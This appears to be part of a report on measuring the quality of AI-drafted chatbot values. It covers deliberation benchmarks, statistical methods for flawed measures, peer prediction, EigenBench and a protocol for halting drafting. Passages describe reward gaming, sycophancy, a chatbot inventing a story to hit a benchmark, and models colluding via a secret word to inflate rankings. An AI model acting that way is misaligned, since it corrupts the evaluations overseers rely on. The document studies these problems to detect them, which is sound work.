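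*DeliberationBench* uses 65 policy proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 393 to 962 participants each. The proposals cover taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting reform, and the behavior of AI chatbots. The chatbot proposals are close to draft values. One is that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default, and another is that they should rely mainly on globally recognized authorities such as the World Health Organization.

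In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, talked with a chatbot, and rated them again. Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel as a control. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. People who discussed their topic sent an average of 6.6 messages over 10 minutes.

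About 44 percent of them said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. The average shifts on the proposals correlated with the shifts in the deliberative polls, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The shifts among people who had talked about travel showed no such correlation, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it. The p-values indicate that the correlations were probably not due to chance, but they don't measure how closely the shifts matched.

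The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation of people's ratings, fell by 0.13 points in the deliberative polls. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't change significantly after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chatbots told people what they wanted to hear, though their data don't confirm this. The increase in spread is also less certain than the correlation, because the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

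An average can hide differences in how people's opinions change. If everyone in a deliberative poll moves up by half a point, the average rises by 0.5. It also rises by 0.5 if half the people who talk with a chatbot move up by 2 points and the other half move down by 1. An organizer who compared only the averages would conclude that the chatbot had the same effect as deliberation, even though it moved people in opposite directions.

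The six models had very similar effects on opinion, but users rated them quite differently. Users found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 significantly lower ratings on most of these qualities. So users' ratings of a conversation were a poor guide to how much it had influenced them. All six models are now old, and newer ones might differ more.

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the benchmark. A chatbot may move opinion in the same direction as deliberation for different reasons. Suppose deliberators' support for a privacy rule rises from 5 to 6 because they learn about the advertisers. A chatbot that invents a story about a data leak could produce the same rise and get the same score. If developers reward the match itself, the model may learn to produce it by any means that works, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

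Training on the benchmark could also penalize a chatbot for doing better than the polls. The chatbot might tell people an important fact that the deliberators never heard, and so move opinion the other way. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating the cause of each large divergence, especially if the shift would benefit the company that made the model. They also note that the polls go out of date, and they left out immigration because relevant information had changed since the last poll.

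### Shared errors and the briefing material

A more basic objection, which applies even when nobody trains on the result, is that deliberators who learn from the same material may all make the same mistake. The three Scottish juries also ran this risk. Suppose the town recruits 300 residents, and their briefing describes the service partners as "local organizations". The residents discuss the draft respectfully for a weekend and approve it by a large majority. Their discourse scores are high and their reasons fit their preferences, but they never learn about the advertisers.

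Some evidence suggests that information matters more than discussion. Li and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer, which found that members of citizens' juries changed their attitudes more while gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions. Learning the facts is part of a jury's purpose, so this isn't a flaw in itself, but it gives whoever selects the facts considerable power over the verdict.

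Niemeyer and colleagues considered whether experts' framing could explain their results. They say framing could conceivably raise their index, but it would have to be very comprehensive and persuasive in a group that hears competing views. They found no sign that this had happened. They add that there is nothing wrong with deliberators accepting an expert's framework after thinking about it.

They have a stronger answer to the worry about conformity. If people had merely adopted the group's favorite policy, their preferences would have become more alike without a matching change in their reasons, and the index would have fallen. Both arguments concern pressure from someone in the room, and neither helps when every witness and every document leaves out the same fact.

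The town could measure how much the briefing matters. Two teams with different political views would each write a briefing without seeing the other's, and the organizer would randomly assign one briefing to each small group. If approval of a principle is 75 percent with one briefing and 50 percent with the other, the verdict depends heavily on the briefing, and the organizer should find out which facts made the difference. With 300 people per briefing in groups of ten, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 14 points, assuming that members of the same group end up with views only slightly more alike than those of strangers. The test would not show the effect of anything that both teams left out.

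A proceduralist can reply that every standard depends on fallible people, and that deliberation at least makes their mistakes easier to challenge. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people don't have to agree on which way opinion should move, only on whether the process was legitimate. Someone who dislikes the verdict can point to a missing witness or a misleading sentence in the briefing, and people on the other side may accept the complaint even if they like the result. In the example, a proceduralist would agree that the description of the partners was misleading and that the town should run the process again.

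This is a good answer to errors that come from a defective process. But people have to judge the advertisers relevant before they can call the briefing defective, and they may disagree about less obvious omissions. One resident thinks the briefing should describe how a family lost its home, while another considers the story manipulative. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts can't choose briefing material from a "view from nowhere".

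The reply also doesn't deal with errors that survive a fair process, such as long-standing residents' bias toward themselves. If the process is fair and the residents hear the newcomers' case in full but still reject it, a strict proceduralist has to accept that verdict. A strict proceduralist also needs a rule for cases where two equally fair juries disagree, as happened in Manchester and York.

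The procedural reply is more persuasive as an argument about authority. Residents who lose the vote have a reason to accept a rule that came from a fair discussion, even if they think it is mistaken. That may be enough to justify adopting a draft for now. The town can treat the verdict as evidence that the draft is good only if it also has some confidence that the deliberators had the relevant facts and got their information from people with no stake in the answer. If the AI system that wrote the draft also writes the briefing, it can steer the deliberators' conclusions toward its own text, and a match between the two would then be very weak evidence of the draft's quality.

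## How can flawed measures be tested and combined?

Doctors and veterinarians often evaluate diagnostic tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly. They can still estimate how often the tests are wrong by studying when they agree. The town can use the same statistical methods on its measures of draft values, but the necessary assumptions are harder to defend for values than for diseases.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

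The best-known method, published by Hui and Walter in 1980, uses two tests and two populations. According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, it assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, that each test works equally well in both, and that the tests make their errors independently. Independence here means that if you already know whether an animal is sick, one test's result doesn't help you predict the other's.

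Suppose the town wants to find seriously flawed principles. An expert panel and a group of paid critics each check 1,000 principles from each of two drafting systems. The panel catches 80 percent of the flawed principles and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones. The critics catch 70 percent and wrongly flag 20 percent. Twenty percent of the first system's principles are flawed, compared with 60 percent of the second's. The organizer knows none of these percentages and sees only the counts.

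| Who flags the principle | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 128 | 344 |
| Only the panel | 112 | 176 |
| Only the critics | 172 | 156 |
| Neither | 588 | 324 |

The first row follows from this formula:

P(both flag) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

Se is a test's sensitivity, the share of flawed principles it flags. Sp is its specificity, the share of sound principles it passes, and p is the share of principles that are flawed. For the first system, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. The other rows have similar formulas. Each column must add up to 1,000, so only three of its numbers are independent. The organizer therefore has six independent numbers and six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two shares of flawed principles. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*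 gives the general rule that R tests need at least R ÷ (2^(R−1) − 1) populations, so three tests need only one population.

The equations have a second solution, in which the labels "flawed" and "sound" are swapped and both tests are usually wrong. To rule it out, the organizer has to assume that the tests are better than chance. That is easy to accept when testing for a disease, but when testing values, the organizer is assuming part of what the town wants to find out.

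Shared error is a bigger problem. Suppose another 100 of the first system's principles have a flaw that neither group can see, such as a phrase that everyone misreads. Both groups judge these principles as they would sound ones, so the table doesn't change and the method still reports that the panel catches 80 percent of flaws. In fact, the panel flags 160 of the 200 principles with visible flaws and about 10 of the 100 with hidden ones, or 57 percent overall. The method measures only how well the tests catch flaws that at least one of them can detect.

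*Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests on sheep and goats. Two of the tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers could not assume that their errors were independent and added terms to the model to allow for a connection. But *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the estimates always depend to some extent on the model the researcher chooses. Veterinarians can choose a model partly from what they know about antibodies and bacteria, while the town has much less to guide it when it decides whether experts and critics tend to miss the same problems.

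### Three measures and a common factor

Many measures of draft values produce scores instead of a yes or no. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking whether a score agrees with related measures (convergent validity) and not with unrelated ones (discriminant validity), two of the signs of validity mentioned earlier. They recommended measuring several traits by several methods, since two scores may be similar only because they come from the same questionnaire or the same people.

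For example, residents and experts each rate a set of drafts for quality and for how pleasant they are to read. The two groups' quality ratings correlate at 0.45. Within each group, quality and pleasantness correlate at 0.70 or more, so a group's quality ratings match its own pleasantness ratings more closely than the other group's quality ratings. If the two groups' pleasantness ratings correlate at 0.6, a shared taste in prose could by itself produce a correlation of about 0.3 between their quality ratings (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7). Most of the apparent agreement about quality might then be agreement about style.

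With three measures, an organizer can estimate how closely each one follows whatever they have in common. Suppose the town scores many drafts by an expert panel's rating (measure 1), residents' approval after reflection (measure 2), and the behavior of a chatbot that follows the draft (measure 3). The correlations are:

- Panel and residents: 0.48
- Panel and behavior: 0.40
- Residents and behavior: 0.30

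If a single common factor explains these correlations and the remaining errors are independent, each correlation is the product of two measures' correlations with the factor. The panel's correlation with the factor is then:

λ₁ = √(r₁₂ × r₁₃ ÷ r₂₃) = √(0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.6 for the residents and 0.5 for the behavior test.

Now suppose that the panel and the residents read the same briefing, and its omissions push their scores in the same direction. This shared error raises their correlation by 0.2, to 0.68. The formula now gives about 0.95 for the panel, 0.71 for the residents and 0.42 for the behavior test. The shared error makes the panel look almost perfect and makes the behavior test, which doesn't have that error, look worse than it is. An organizer who weighted the measures by these estimates would give the most influence to the two that share the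 error.

If the shared error added more than 0.27, the panel's estimated correlation with the factor would exceed 1, which is impossible, so the organizer would know that something was wrong. Smaller shared errors would not be detected this way, because three correlations are just enough to estimate three unknowns, with none left to check the assumptions. A fourth measure makes a check possible. If one factor explains all the correlations, then r₁₂ × r₃₄, r₁₃ × r₂₄ and r₁₄ × r₂₃ must be equal. If the fourth measure correlates 0.7 with the factor, each product is 0.168 without the shared error. The shared error raises the first product to 0.238 and leaves the others unchanged, which points to the pair of measures at fault.

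Four measures may pass this check because they share something other than quality. If experts, residents and the people who grade the chatbot's replies all respond to persuasive writing, the common factor may be persuasiveness. The arithmetic would look the same, because it doesn't depend on what the common factor is. The town can test for this by rewriting some drafts in flat prose while keeping the rules the same. If the scores drop sharply, much of the common factor is style.

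The estimates also require many drafts. With 50 drafts, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.53. Putting 0.53 into the formula lowers the panel's correlation with the factor from 0.8 to 0.6.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Another group of methods is designed to find information that most people lack. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted. "No" gets more votes than people predict, so the method selects it.

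The theory involves two possible worlds. 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would say yes if it were not. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. When 60 percent say yes, that is fewer than predicted. Prelec and colleagues prove that with ideal respondents the method picks the best answer that the available evidence supports. They tested it on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting.

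*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to rankings and found that even a little information about people's predictions helped it beat standard voting rules. The questions also had known answers, and a 2021 version of the paper lists their topics as geography, movies and artwork. None of these experiments included moral questions.

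The method suits questions about what a draft permits. Residents who know that "service partners" includes advertisers probably also know that most of their neighbors have not noticed. The method is much less suitable for deciding what the draft should permit, because a minority may have different values rather than better information. Suppose 10 percent of residents want the chatbot to refuse to help newcomers. They expect 15 percent of residents to agree, while everyone else expects 2 percent. The average prediction is 3.3 percent, which is below the actual 10 percent, so the method would select refusing newcomers as the surprisingly popular answer. A commenter on Stuart_Armstrong's *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?* (2017) raised the same worry, using the question of whether homeopathy cures cancer. Believers know they are outnumbered, but other people may not know how many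 believers there are.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards people for answers that carry information about other people's answers, so it doesn't need a key. One version is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) explain in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, it gives each answer an information score:

information score = log(actual share of the answer ÷ predicted share)

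The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30 percent of residents object to a principle and the predicted share is 15 percent, each resident who objects earns log 2, or about 0.69 points. Residents also earn points for accurate predictions. In a large group whose members start with the same beliefs and update them rationally, nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest, because people treat their own opinion as evidence about others and so expect it to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

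Mytsyk and colleagues used this score to train a language model not to change its answers under pressure from users. They sampled a group of answers to each true-or-false question and rewarded the surprisingly common ones. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. But the researchers point out that the score is based on the model's beliefs, which may be wrong.

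Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a different score. A small model called the expert first estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant's score is:

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

Suppose the expert gives Ben's answer a probability of 0.4, then raises it to 0.6 after reading Ana's. Ana scores log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. A vague answer that leaves the estimate at 0.4 scores zero, and a misleading one that lowers it to 0.2 scores −0.69. The guarantee of honesty again requires shared starting beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and diverse enough pool of participants and experts can approximately replace this assumption.

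Researchers have tried the Bayesian Truth Serum on moral questions, including whether torture is permissible, to encourage honest answers rather than to identify the right ones. Later experiments have cast doubt on whether it reliably encourages honesty. In a vote on draft values, dishonesty is usually a smaller problem than sincere bias. Residents who sincerely favor long-standing residents over newcomers will say so, and if most residents share that preference, their answers will predict one another well.

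### Planting known flaws

An organizer can learn more about a measure by testing it on drafts with known flaws. The organizer starts with reasonable drafts and adds a contradiction to one, a loophole for advertisers to another, and an unfair priority to a third, then makes harmless edits of the same length to other drafts. The people or systems applying the measure aren't told which drafts have flaws. Landes and colleagues used a similar method when they planted absurd reasons in moral advice.

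If a measure catches 30 of 40 planted flaws, its estimated catch rate is 75 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 86 percent. Software engineers use such rates to estimate how many faults they have missed. Suppose the same measure finds 12 real flaws in the finished drafts. If it catches real flaws as often as planted ones, there are about 16 in total, so about four remain. Given the range of plausible catch rates, the number missed could be anywhere from two to eight.

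The organizer should also hide the same flaws in both plain and polished prose. A measure that catches 90 percent of the flaws in plain drafts but 50 percent in polished ones averages 70 percent. The average alone would not show that the measure misses half the flaws in polished drafts, the kind an approval-seeking system is most likely to produce.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction by instructing one copy of a model to answer honestly and another copy to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on which models served as participants and expert, so the method was worse than chance at the low end. In another experiment with four participants, one expert favored deceptive answers once at least half of the participants were deceptive, though a smaller expert mostly did not. Testing the method with only one deceptive participant would have missed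 this problem.

People plant only the flaws they can think of. Someone who sees nothing wrong with serving long-standing residents first, for example, will not plant that rule as a flaw. A high catch rate is therefore only modest evidence for a measure, though a low one is a good reason to drop it. The town can get a wider range of flaws by asking groups that disagree about the draft to contribute them separately.

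### Trying the measure where answers exist

Researchers can test a measure that needs no answer key on questions that have one. They hide the key, apply the measure, and then check the results against the key. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2026) tested their method, *EigenBench*, this way.

EigenBench ranks language models by how well their behavior fits a constitution. Two models respond to the same everyday question, usually one from the forum site Reddit. A third model reads the constitution, comments on each response separately, and chooses the better one. It judges the pair in both orders, and if its choice changes with the order, the method records a tie. The responding models aren't shown the constitution, and the judge isn't told which models wrote the responses.

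From about 30,000 such comparisons per constitution, the researchers estimate how much each model i trusts each model j, written Tᵢⱼ. A model's final score is:

tⱼ = sum over all judges i of tᵢ × Tᵢⱼ

Each judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score, much as PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages. The method assumes that models that follow the constitution more closely also judge other models better. Chang and colleagues find this plausible for kindness but less so for traits such as plain speaking.

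The weighting can also strengthen a shared error. Suppose models A and B share a bias, and each gives 45 percent of its trust to A, 45 percent to B and 10 percent to C. C gives 20 percent to each of them and 60 percent to itself. C scores 0.27 in a simple average but only 0.20 with the weighting, because the two biased judges raise each other's influence.

Chang and colleagues tested EigenBench against an answer key using GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Fifteen models answered the questions and chose between one another's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their actual accuracy. This gives a Kendall's tau of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

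Most of this success came from separating strong models from weak ones. EigenBench ranked the four least accurate models in the correct order, but among the nine most accurate it ordered only 25 of 36 pairs correctly (tau = 0.39). It ranked the third most accurate model eighth and the fourth most accurate first. An organizer who has already discarded the obviously bad drafts has to choose among the good ones, which is harder.

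The researchers also compared the models with people. Seven people, including some of the authors, judged responses by the same eight criteria for kindness. The average distance between two people's scores was 0.313, the same as between a person and a model, but the average for people included each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros, it rises to about 0.37, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. This supports the claim that models can stand in for human judges of kindness, at least for these seven people, but it doesn't show that either group judges kindness well.

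Two further experiments tested EigenBench on models that had been altered in known ways. In the first, a small model trained to be "loving" scored 1573 on a constitution about love, compared with 1426 for the same model without that training, so the method detected the change. In the second, the researchers instructed some models to use a secret word and to prefer responses containing it. The colluding models' scores rose quickly as their number grew, although the scores of the three honest models barely changed relative to one another.

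None of this shows that EigenBench can identify good values. Science questions have answers that knowledgeable models tend to reach independently, so their agreement is informative. But models may agree about values only because they learned from similar text. EigenBench also takes the constitution as given, so it could just as easily rank chatbots by how faithfully they serve advertisers. The researchers used it to rank models on kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, a philosophy that gives all living things inherent worth, but the rankings didn't indicate which values were better.

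Tests by Qiu and colleagues also provide direct evidence that success on science questions may not carry over to other subjects. Average peer prediction scores correlated with accuracy at 0.66 across science and math topics, but only 0.33 across other topics. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. All these questions had answer keys, so the method failed even on questions that were not about values.

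Answer keys are still useful for estimating shared error. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions and to none of 530 math questions. The researchers counted four of the six as genuine errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all four models had learned. Models from different companies can therefore agree on a wrong answer, and adding a similar fifth model would probably not reveal the reason.

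### Testing on past moral change

An organizer can test a measure on values that people once approved of but nearly everyone now rejects, to see whether it would have exposed them at the time. For example, the town could collect statements for and against slavery from before abolition and have panels or AI models judge them by the proposed measure. If a well-written defense of slavery gets a high score, the measure has failed on a case where few people doubt the answer.

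Keeping later knowledge out of such a test is hard because judges today already know which side won. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tools that could reduce this problem. They trained 18 language models on historical text, two for each century from the 13th to the 21st, and used 5,104 questions to describe each model's values along 19 dimensions. One task gives a training method the values of successive centuries and scores it on how close it comes to the values of later ones.

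The results don't yet favor any one approach. When the researchers trained models directly on preferences, a method that only kept up with current values scored 31.7, and the best method that projected trends forward scored 31.3. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best scores were 23.3 for keeping up and 29.5 for projecting. The researchers call these results exploratory. The text is almost entirely in English, and the historical models reflect the values of their time only weakly, perhaps because they were built from modern models. *ProgressGym* compares training methods, and nobody has yet used it to test measures like the town's.

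Its target also raises a philosophical problem. The researchers use later values as the target without assuming which direction of change is progress, so a measure that predicted a society would become crueler would score as well as one that predicted the end of slavery. An organizer can avoid this by choosing only changes that nearly everyone now considers improvements, but that choice depends on present approval. History also offers few clear cases, and in many of them people extend rights to a group they used to exclude. A measure could do well on these cases by always favoring inclusion and still be useless for weighing privacy against speed.

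### Watching for divergence under pressure

The fourth test tracks how a measure's scores change as selection for approval gets stronger. The organizer has the drafting system write batches of 1, 4, 10 and 100 drafts, selects the most approved draft from each batch, and scores it with the measure. Repeating this many times gives an average score for each batch size. The system must not use the measure to write or select drafts.

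In the earlier example of the careful, ordinary and flattering drafts, suppose measure A depends 90 percent on quality and 10 percent on superficial appeal, while measure B depends 50 percent on each.

| Drafts written | Approval | Measure A | Measure B | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

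The organizer cannot see the last column. Measure A gives the town the warning it needs, because it rises and then falls while approval keeps rising. Measure B rises throughout because appeal inflates both it and approval. An organizer who relied on Measure B would think heavy selection was working.

Without the last column, however, the same figures have other explanations. A measure may fall because it penalizes something harmless that people like, such as friendly wording. It may rise along with approval because the drafts are improving. The organizer therefore also needs to test the measure on drafts with planted flaws. If it reliably catches flaws in polished prose and falls as selection gets stronger, a Goodhart gap is the more likely explanation. The organizer should also read the selected drafts from each stage, since a fall in the score doesn't identify the flaw.

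### A protocol for combining measures

Averaging all the measures into one score can hide a serious problem. Suppose four measures give one draft 90, 85, 80 and 20, and another 70, 70, 68 and 66. The first draft has a slightly higher average, even though its score of 20 indicates a serious flaw. Averaging works well for repeated readings of the same thing, such as scores from several similar panels. When measures detect different flaws, requiring a minimum score on each is better.

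The town could proceed as follows:

1. **List the likely errors.** Before choosing measures, the organizer writes down what could inflate approval, such as polished prose, a biased briefing, local loyalties or vague wording. For each error, the town includes at least one measure that is unlikely to share it. Newcomers can check for local loyalties, and a test of the chatbot's behavior can expose vague wording.
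2. **Test the measures.** Each one has to catch a set share of planted flaws, in polished as well as plain prose. The organizer also tries it on questions with answers and, where possible, on historical cases.
3. **Fix the rules in advance.** The organizer publishes the questions, the sample sizes, the minimum scores and the method of combining them before anyone sees a draft. Otherwise, people who like the result can drop whichever measure disagrees with it.
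4. **Keep some measures out of training.** The drafting system can learn from one or two measures. The rest stay locked until the organizer needs them, and the final check uses people who have not judged earlier versions, since repeated use would let the system adapt to them. Hewitt and colleagues gave a similar warning against training on DeliberationBench.
5. **Decide what stops the process.** The organizer sets the disagreement that will halt drafting and names someone outside the drafting team who can allow it to resume.

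The halt rule has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose the town has four locked measures. Each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm on a sound draft and a 70 percent chance of detecting a serious problem. If their errors are independent, the two simplest rules perform like this:

| Rule | False alarms | Problems detected |
|---|---|---|
| Halt if any measure raises an alarm | 19% | 99% |
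| Halt if at least two do | 1% | 92% |

The second rule looks better, but it depends heavily on the measures being independent. Suppose three of them share a blind spot and flag a hidden loophole no more often than they flag a sound draft. The fourth still has a 70 percent chance of detecting the loophole, but a second measure is unlikely to flag it too. Because the rule requires agreement, it would halt the process only about 10 percent of the time and would usually discard the warning from the one measure that works.

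The town can reduce this risk by stopping drafting when either two measures fall below their minimums or any one measure reveals a specific flaw that others can check. For example, a paid critic who shows that "service partners" includes advertisers should be able to stop drafting regardless of the other three measures. If only one measure scores low and there is no explanation, the town would repeat that measure with new people.

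After a halt, the organizer should look for the cause before anyone changes the draft. If the drafting team just revises the text until the low measure recovers, that measure becomes another target. If the cause is a flaw in the draft, the team can fix it and submit the new version to people who have not seen the old one. The measures may also disagree because long-standing residents and newcomers want different things. More testing won't settle that, so the town should publish the disagreement and let residents decide what to do.
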